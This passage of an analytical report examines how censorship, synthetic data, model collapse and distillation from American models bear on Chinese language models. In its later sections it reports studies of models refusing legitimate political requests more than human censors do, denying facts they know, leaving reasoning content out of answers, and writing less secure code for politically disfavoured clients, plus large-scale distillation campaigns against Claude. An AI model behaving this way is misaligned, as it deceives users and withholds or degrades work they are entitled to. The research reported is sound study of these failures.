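The best results came from using both kinds of text. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained models of 124 million to 774 million parameters on Indonesian and Tamil. These are the scores of the largest Indonesian models:

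| Training text (tokens) | Sentiment | Logical inference | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native only (4.3 billion) | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Translated only (2.9 billion) | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| Translated (2.9 billion), then native (1 billion) | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 |

Models trained on translated text and then on a quarter as much native text equalled or beat models trained on native text alone at sentiment and inference. They remained worse at recognising toxic language, which depends on slurs and insinuations that Indonesians use and English writers don't. Chinese political talk also has its own allusions and code words, so it is probably closer to toxic language than to logical inference.

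None of these comparisons tested Chinese, but they agree with Takase and Honda's Japanese results, in which general ability grew with training in any language and cultural knowledge grew with native text. Translation may also help models learn facts, since Gaber and colleagues' larger model needed about 17 documents in one language to match one document in the other. If a translated page teaches a fact as well as a native page does, translating one English account of an event into Chinese would help a model's Chinese answers as much as adding about 16 more English accounts.

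Chinese companies may not be free to use translation this way for censored events, because the national standard requires them to filter all training data, including translated pages. Translation is more useful for replacing harmless text lost to the rule that excludes whole sources, such as a banned newspaper's football reports.

### Rewriting, textbooks and worked reasoning

Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, can also make better use of the text a developer already has. In *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a model to rate documents in open Chinese corpora from 0 to 5 for educational value, and only 17.5 per cent scored above 3. A developer could discard the rest or have a model improve them.

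The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing pages. Zamir and colleagues had a model treat each page as a rough draft, improve its clarity and structure, and expand on the subject. Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model turn 10 billion tokens of English web pages into multiple-choice questions and answers, which gave the model trained on them practice at that format.

Yu and colleagues also generated textbook-style lessons, starting from 5.6 million entries in Baidu's encyclopedia, a million answers from Zhihu and 2 million technical blog posts. They prompted a model to turn each into school or college textbook chapters, stories or step-by-step guides. Ordinary chat models produced text closer to an outline, so the team used a 9-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model GLM that could write at length. After removing near-duplicates, they had 15 million documents.

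Yu and colleagues trained models of about 2 billion parameters on the lessons, on their filtered web text and on a random sample of unfiltered text. On C-Eval and a similar Chinese knowledge test, the filtered web text produced a clear gain and the lessons only a small one. The researchers attribute the small gain to repetitive styles and heavy formatting, and recommend mixing the lessons with real text. About 70 per cent of the source material for the lessons came from Baidu's encyclopedia, which has to comply with Chinese censorship, so the lessons probably repeat its omissions.

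*CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence extracted worked reasoning from ordinary documents. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 divide each document into sections, summarise each section, combine the summaries into a chain of reasoning and write the main question the document answers. Each training example contains the question, the reasoning and the original document. The team made 4.5 billion of these chains, totalling about 400 billion tokens, from web pages, code, mathematics, academic papers and encyclopedias.

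A model of about half a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens from the full CCI4.0 corpus scored about as well as one trained on 30 billion tokens of high-quality Nemotron-CC text. It is hard to tell from this how much the reasoning examples helped, because they were only one part of the corpus. The scores were also averaged over English and Chinese tests, which favours a bilingual corpus over Nemotron-CC's English text.

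Alibaba, one of the leading labs, used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of Qwen3's training tokens. That means at least 2 trillion, or about 6 per cent of the corpus.

### The limits of generated text

A model that writes training text can rearrange, explain and combine facts, but it has no access to events outside its sources. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let X be what happened at a protest, Z everything the generating model has to work with (its parameters and the source documents), and Y the text it writes. If the model can learn about X only through Z, then

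I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If neither the model nor its sources contain the number of people arrested, any number in the generated text is a guess, and a million generated articles contain no more information about the arrests than one does.

In mathematics and programming, correct answers follow from known rules, so a model can write new problems and a program can check many of the solutions. Synthetic data can therefore add useful training examples where no human text exists. This makes synthetic text best at filling gaps in subjects that censors leave alone.

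### Model collapse

Joe Buccino warns in a C4ISRNET essay that model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on earlier models' output, will harm China most because the Great Firewall shuts out fresh human writing. He argues that companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance fill their platforms with machine-written text, which then becomes training data for later models.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse. They fine-tuned a language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when developers train models on synthetic data alone.

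Rare subjects are especially vulnerable. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain village festival, and that a model writes a million documents in the same proportions. The chance that none of them mentions the festival is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't write about the festival, and neither can any later model in the chain. Other errors also build up, because each model learns the mistakes of the one before it.

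*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a proof for a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve in many dimensions and each generation learns only from the last one's output. After T generations, the expected distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at least

1 − exp(−T² d / (128π n))

where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample used in any generation. With ten samples for each dimension, the minimum distance is about 0.02 after 10 generations, 0.46 after 50 and 0.92 after 100. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. Keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the result.

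A toy calculation shows why real text helps. Let s be the share of human text that concerns some subject, and r the share of each new corpus that people wrote. Suppose that a model writing the rest reproduces a fraction k of the subject's share in its own training data. Then

next share = r·s + (1 − r)·k·(current share)

and the share settles at s·r / (1 − (1 − r)·k). If k is 0.9, so that the subject loses a tenth of its share in each generation of machine writing, the results are:

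| Human-written part of each new corpus | Subject's final share, compared with human text |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 77% | 97% |

The loss persists in a mixed corpus but stops growing. Work published in 2024 supports the same conclusion for actual models. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers found that the error levels off if developers add synthetic data to the real data rather than replace the real data with it, though several also found that the share of real data must stay fairly high.

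*Context Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. The proof concerns a simplified regression problem, and a model can stop improving without getting worse with every generation. But if the result applied to language models, it would be a problem for developers everywhere, since machine-written text is now found across the web.

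Developers have not seen model collapse in practice so far. The Korean study *KORMo* (2025) trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, one on English web text and the other on machine-written English. The second did slightly better, averaging 45.7 against 44.5. The study then trained a Korean and English model of 10.8 billion parameters, with 69 per cent of the Korean text synthetic. It found no instability, and the model performed about as well as comparable multilingual ones. However, these experiments covered only one round of machine writing, and collapse builds up over many rounds.

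Training on synthetic data can also do damage that average scores don't show. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning on synthetic data made a model's strong skills stronger and its weak ones weaker. A model is likely to be weak in subjects that censors have left thinly covered.

### Is China's corpus a closed loop?

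Chinese developers train on large amounts of text in other languages, so they are not cut off from fresh human writing in the way Buccino's argument requires. Takase and Honda estimate that about 77 per cent of Qwen3's training text was not in Chinese, and CCI4.0 contains 22.5 terabytes of English web text and 5.2 terabytes of Chinese. If machines had written every Chinese document in Qwen3's corpus and people had written all the others, the human share would be about 77 per cent, as in the last row of the table. The true share is uncertain because some of the English text is also synthetic, but Qwen3 is very far from a model that learns only from its own output.

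Buccino also conflates propaganda with machine-written text. Model collapse occurs when models are trained on other models' output, whereas a state newspaper's account of a protest is human writing, however misleading. Training on many such accounts will give a model a political slant, as Waight and colleagues found, but the slant need not grow with each generation of models. People in China also continue to write about cooking, medicine and football despite censorship, although closed platforms keep some of that text from developers.

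Buccino's essay offers no measurements, as the news site Developments Today noted in its summary. He writes that Chinese models struggle with original synthesis, but his examples are questions about repression, which models may refuse to answer because of their post-training.

Some Chinese researchers worry about model collapse, but in military systems. Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* (2026) reports their warning that it could make strategic assessments less accurate. Military models are more plausibly trained in a closed loop than chatbots are, since little real combat data exists and developers are likely to rely on simulations.

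General models are most likely to end up learning from machine-written text on subjects that only Chinese writers cover, such as local customs, new slang and events in small towns. English text can't replenish these subjects, so they depend on the share of Chinese text that people wrote. If censors delete what people write about a subject while machines keep producing bland articles around it, each generation of models could know less about that subject, even while improving at mathematics.

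## Distillation from foreign models

Chinese developers can also train on text written by foreign companies' models. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. An American teacher was trained on a corpus that no Chinese censor had filtered, and it may reason or program better than any model made in China. Alibaba did something similar when it used its earlier models to write synthetic text for Qwen3, but a foreign teacher can add knowledge that a lab's own models lack.

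### What passes from teacher to student

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a precise version of the technique in 2015. At every position in a text, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. The penalty is

−Σ p(v) · ln q(v)

added up over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives 90 per cent to Canberra, 8 per cent to Sydney and 2 per cent to everything else. From this one position the student learns the answer and also learns that Sydney is the most tempting mistake.

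A company copying a rival's model usually can't do this. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains that commercial services don't give customers the information it requires. They return text, which the customer uses to train the student with the ordinary pretraining penalty, −ln q for each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher samples its tokens from its own probabilities, this penalty averaged over many answers equals the sum above. But a single answer shows only that the teacher wrote "Canberra", and the student would need dozens of answers to learn anything about Sydney. Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" better describes what companies now call distillation.

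A student model can learn from a teacher without copying its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a teacher: writing new tasks and answers, setting out its reasoning step by step, removing errors and duplicates from a corpus, and grading the student's own attempts.

### The accusations of 2026

American complaints about distillation go back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public (2026). In February 2026 three American companies made more detailed allegations. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had collected its models' outputs for distillation, according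 to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported that a single campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to obtain its model's reasoning, but CNAS notes that Google did not name the company behind it.

The fullest account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed to three Chinese labs more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with the company's Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures, most of them much larger.

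| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Targets reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe answers | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | no figure |
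| Alibaba | not named | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, all of which are later than Qwen3.

Nearly all the targets are skills that censors do not restrict. The exception is DeepSeek's request for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If so, an American model was helping a Chinese company comply with censorship. Anthropic's list of targets does not include recovering history that censors had deleted.

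Anthropic competes with these labs and supports controls on chip exports. In the February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Outsiders can't check its attributions because Anthropic holds the account records. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, so the practice is probably real, but their reports don't show how much it helped the labs.

In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In the same memorandum to federal agencies, officials wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). The office told departments to share intelligence with American developers and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but it announced no sanctions,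 and The Next Web described the memorandum as a policy statement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the recent moves as an American effort to align Congress and the executive behind one agenda.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies…* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and both American models came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek therefore could not have used them to train the original R1, though it could have used them for later versions of V3.

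### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument was most heated over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot claimed that K3 was on a par with leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Cheung, 2026, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

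Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, adding sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They argued that officials had not justified the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

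Xian's dates are good evidence that K3 is not mainly a copy of Fable, because pretraining a frontier model takes far longer than two weeks. They do not rule out a late round of post-training on Fable's answers or disprove the charge that Moonshot distilled older Claude models. There is little public evidence about Fable itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 but did not say how much. The only attempt to distil Fable that Anthropic described in September was by Zhipu, which eventually gave up.

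Anthropic also reported that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, and presented the replies as Kimi's. If that is right, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been partly testing Claude. Tests on a downloaded copy of a model do not have this problem.

Cheung cites another kind of evidence. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people have posted many conversations with American chatbots online, and a model could pick up the wrong identity from ordinary web pages.

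### How much the student gains

To judge the effect of the February campaigns, Lambert first estimated their size in tokens. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had at least 16.4 million exchanges, so

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

which he gave as 150 to 400 billion. That is about 1 per cent of Qwen3's 36-trillion-token corpus at most, but it is a lot for post-training. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of sample answers for its own model, Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, if they were as long as he assumed.

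Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. By his method they amount to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is not obviously negligible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it would have learned less from the same amount of text.

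Lambert thinks distillation helps, but unevenly. A lab with no good way to train a particular skill can improve very quickly by copying the model that is best at it. In early 2026 Claude was a valuable teacher because it was unusually good at long tasks using software tools, though Lambert expected that advantage to shrink within months. The outputs are also hard to use. Researchers have often found that text from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, so a lab has to work out what to collect and how to mix it with its own data.

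Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial mainly because of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program or another model checks each attempt. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and, in many versions, those in failed attempts less probable. This works well only if the attempts come from the student, the model being trained, because another model's attempts contain steps the student would rarely take and don't reveal the student's mistakes. Producing these attempts uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and a lab can't get them from a rival.

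*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument more strongly. Its author thinks distilled text mainly gives a model a start, and the large gains then come from reinforcement learning. Even that start is optional, because DeepSeek trained one version of R1 directly from a pretrained model, without any sample reasoning. That version worked, though it was less efficient and slightly odd. The author concludes that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much.

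A foreign model can still help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. A program can mark arithmetic, but judging whether a long piece of software does what the user wanted requires a capable model. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude for this kind of grading, among other things. DeepSeek's experiment also doesn't prove complete independence from foreign models, because the pretrained model may have been trained on text from the open web that American chatbots wrote.

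### How much of China's progress it explains

Many American officials and analysts think that distillation explains much of China's progress. Anthropic says the rapid advances of the accused labs "depend in significant part" on capabilities they took from American models. Just Security quotes a more modest claim from Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, that distillation is "part of the reason" for that progress.

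CNAS makes the most developed case that distillation matters to Chinese companies. It notes that the amount of model output they allegedly collected is far larger than the 6.4 billion tokens of sample answers that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also argues that, for skilled companies in a fierce market, distilling on this scale would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it brought no benefit. This last argument shows that the companies expect distillation to be worth its price. It does not show that they would fail without it, because that price is low compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

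Nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation on Chinese models. As CNAS acknowledges, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled text, and they lack the model, its data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. Comparing test scores does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be explained by copying or by a decision to spend limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

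The best public figures come from R1, which DeepSeek distilled into several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compares them on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
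| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69 per cent on GPQA, where factual knowledge matters more. Epoch AI calculates that the students needed several times less pretraining compute than usual to reach their GPQA scores, and far less still for MATH. Its evidence from broader sets of tests is poor but also suggests severalfold savings. The author tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but does not close it.

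Most experts who take the accusations seriously do not call distillation decisive. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that it can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have published real innovations. Cheung calls its role important but "not decisive". Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the effect is disputed. They worry that distillation leads people to overestimate how independent Chinese companies are, much as American policymakers overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the Cold War.

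### From censorship to access

Even if distillation from foreign models explained all of China's progress, it would be better evidence of a limit set by chips than of one set by censorship. People who think censorship limits capability could argue that Chinese models are good only because they learn from models trained on uncensored text, and that the limit would appear if this stopped. That would be true only if the labs were using distillation to gain abilities that censorship had kept their own models from learning. The reported targets are mostly coding, tool use and reasoning. Reasoning in mathematics transfers well from English text, which makes up most of Qwen3's corpus, and coding probably does too. The labs do lack computing power, and Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute".

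A lab that depends on distillation is limited by its access to the teacher model. American companies can hide their models' reasoning, check who their customers are and keep their strongest models off the market. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. But every restriction also affects honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access soon.

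Access is also hard to close completely because once one Chinese lab has learned something from an American model and released its own model, others can learn from that one. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone who downloads it can read its full probabilities and use Hinton's original technique.

If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could pay people to write the examples instead. The Zyphra researcher points out that American labs already buy worked solutions from experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and sees no reason why China couldn't do the same. Distillation is cheaper and easier. CNAS takes the small size of China's industry for such data as a sign that its labs depend on American models. Both may be right, in which case losing access would make Chinese progress slower or more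 expensive for a time.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Copying takes time, and the teacher's developer keeps working in the meantime. Suppose that a student comes out m months after its teacher, and that its developer's own training adds as much as g months of progress at the frontier. If distillation passes on everything the teacher can do, the student's lag is

lag = m − g

If the frontier advances by five months while a lab is copying it, and the lab's own work adds two months of progress, the student model is three months behind. Every later student made the same way is also three months behind. A lab that only copies can never lead. A lab catches up only if its own work adds at least as much progress as the frontier makes during the copying.

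Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. This fits the idea that a country relying on distillation stays behind the models it copies, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

Distilled models have occasionally surpassed the models they learned from, so a teacher's outputs do not cap its student's ability. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger and more expensive Opus. He attributes much of this to careful distillation from internal versions of Opus. Anthropic was distilling its own model, however, so it had access that no outsider has. Lambert thinks it unlikely, though possible, that a Chinese model could pass the American frontier in the same way.

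A student can pass its teacher partly because its developer can discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose that a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40 per cent of the time, and that a developer asks for eight solutions to each problem and keeps only those that a program finds correct. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.6^8 ≈ 98%

The student then trains on correct solutions to almost every problem, even though its teacher fails more often than it succeeds. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further. As with other synthetic text, both methods work only where a program can check the answers, so a student is unlikely to learn more about a censored protest than its teacher knows.

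## Censorship added after pretraining, and whether it spreads to other abilities

A Chinese company with a good corpus still has to make its model acceptable to the regulator, and it does much of this in post-training. The effect on how capable the model can become depends partly on whether post-training erases what the model learned from its corpus or only hides it. Post-training might also make the model worse at subjects that censors ignore, as Yaqiu Wang believes censorship does.

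### The rules for a model's answers

GB/T 45654-2025, China's national standard restricting training data, also requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Of these, 29 also apply to training data. The other two, gross errors and useless answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. The political risks include inciting subversion and "harming the national image".

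The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else. The standard recommends testing this with two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. A company samples at least 300 questions from each, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and at most 5 per cent of the second. The second bank has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training a general chatbot to avoid Chinese politics. Its safest option is to train the chatbot to discuss these subjects and give the official account.

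The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's own output, before any further processing. Companies therefore can't comply with a keyword filter alone and have to change the model's parameters.

### What compliance costs

The recommended tests call for a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and at least 3,000 test questions, updated monthly. Staff check by hand at least 1,000 answers, 600 responses to the refusal questions and 4,000 items of training data. At an illustrative five minutes each, those 5,600 checks would take one person about 470 hours, or 12 working weeks.

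The estimate leaves out writing the questions, paying people to monitor the service, and reviewing the sample answers used in safety training, each of which an auditor must approve. Companies must also reassess a model after each important update. Many probably go well beyond the minimum, judging by the much longer question lists that Axios described in 2024. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts from an academy under the industry ministry.

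No company has published how much censorship added after pretraining costs or how long it delays a release, so the second version of the claim, that censorship makes progress slower or costlier, remains plausible but unmeasured. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much in case China ends up with "second-tier status" behind the United States. The authorities had nevertheless removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

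### Where the censorship sits

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's filters, so researchers can test the model itself. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the American security company asked the full DeepSeek-R1 to write code for various clients. R1 refused 45 per cent of the time when the client was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, R1 wrote out reasoning that included a detailed plan for the code. No outside filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's parameters.

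*R1dacted* (2025), which collected more than 10,000 prompts censored by R1, found that distillation passes the censorship on to other models, though imperfectly. Developers can also tighten the censorship with an update. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, quoted by Global Voices, found that answers from R1-0528, a later version of R1, included less about territorial disputes in the South China Sea and defended China's position more emphatically.

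Post-training seems to change how a model responds to sensitive questions more than whether it recognises them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that models that gave very different answers all detected the same political content internally. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. In a wider test of 46 models from 28 labs, refusals specific to Chinese politics were concentrated in models of Chinese origin. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment".

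### Audits of refusals and omissions

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from China, Russia and the West by asking each one about 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3 per cent were refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was born in China, and two Russian models did the same for people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

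Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out their achievements or accusations against them. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention one that at least 80 per cent of the models had mentioned. This measure is weak for China because the models agreed to that extent on only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models were also Western, so a Chinese model could score badly just for emphasising different things.

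Refusals also depend on where a request is set and what the user wants to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. Human censors in China similarly tolerate much criticism but delete posts that could bring people together.

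The models applied the line between criticism and organising less precisely than the human censors do. They refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues suggest that refusing too much is safer for developers, who risk punishment if a forbidden answer gets through.

A model's written reasoning can include information that its answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on each in Chinese. The service blocked 12 topics (1.9 per cent) outright. For another 72 (11.1 per cent), the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. These omissions were most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and never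 occurred for environmental issues or for technology and science.

None of the 20 uncensored topics in the control group produced such an answer either. In a group that small, a rate of 11 per cent would produce no such answers about 9 per cent of the time by chance. But a finer measure, the proportion of keywords from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, differed significantly between the two groups as well. R1 was therefore leaving material from its reasoning out of its answers.

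### Facts the models know but deny

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured a censored model's factual knowledge. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored American model. They kept only facts that appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers and that a second model confirmed. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often answered falsely but sometimes accurately.

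The researchers then fine-tuned the models on honest answers to questions unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the facts that appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The new training contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Qwen3 models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini could. Three much larger models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, had also learned facts that their normal answers left out.

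This suggests that Alibaba did not thoroughly scrub its corpus of these subjects. In the experiments that filtered pretraining data, models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject, and training a model to be honest cannot supply facts that it never read. The national standard also allows some unacceptable text. Its recommended checks pass a corpus if at least 96 per cent of a hand-checked sample and 98 per cent of a larger, automatically checked one are acceptable. Two per cent of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be 720 billion tokens, though much of the unacceptable text might be pornography or defamation. Qwen3 came out before the standard took effect, but the drafters based the standard on a technical document from February 2024.

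The rise from 26 to 73 per cent probably overstates how much censored knowledge survives in general. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, and the facts they tested were well known enough for an American model to repeat. Qwen3 could have learned most of them from English accounts. The result is therefore weak evidence about events that only Chinese writers recorded and censors deleted.

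### Code with sensitive clients

The best evidence that political censorship affects an unrelated skill comes from CrowdStrike's test of R1. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added up to two irrelevant details about the client, such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the wording, including one with no details, and collected 30,250 answers from each model. Another language model judged whether the code was secure. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

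When the prompt had no added details, 19 per cent of R1's programs had security flaws, close to the 16 per cent that Lawfare, an American site on law and security, gives for a Western open model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose by 43 per cent, to 27.2 per cent. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the wording produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2 per cent figure represents 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. Among 120 versions, one or two would do at least that much worse than the baseline by chance. But chance would not explain why the gaps are concentrated in the subjects that Beijing finds most sensitive, so the effect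 is probably real.

Explanations for this are conjecture. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to judge, but suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on about 20 per cent of unrelated tasks, for example by giving malicious advice, compared with none before. CrowdStrike's theory is that R1's political training taught it to associate certain names with bad things, so it does worse work when those names appear.

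According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a narrow lesson can spread because the fine-tuning activates a bad character that the model had already acquired, represented by a small set of directions in its internal numbers. When the researchers removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. The original effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course, so intent matters too. A model trained to decline politely might therefore be affected less than one trained to lie.

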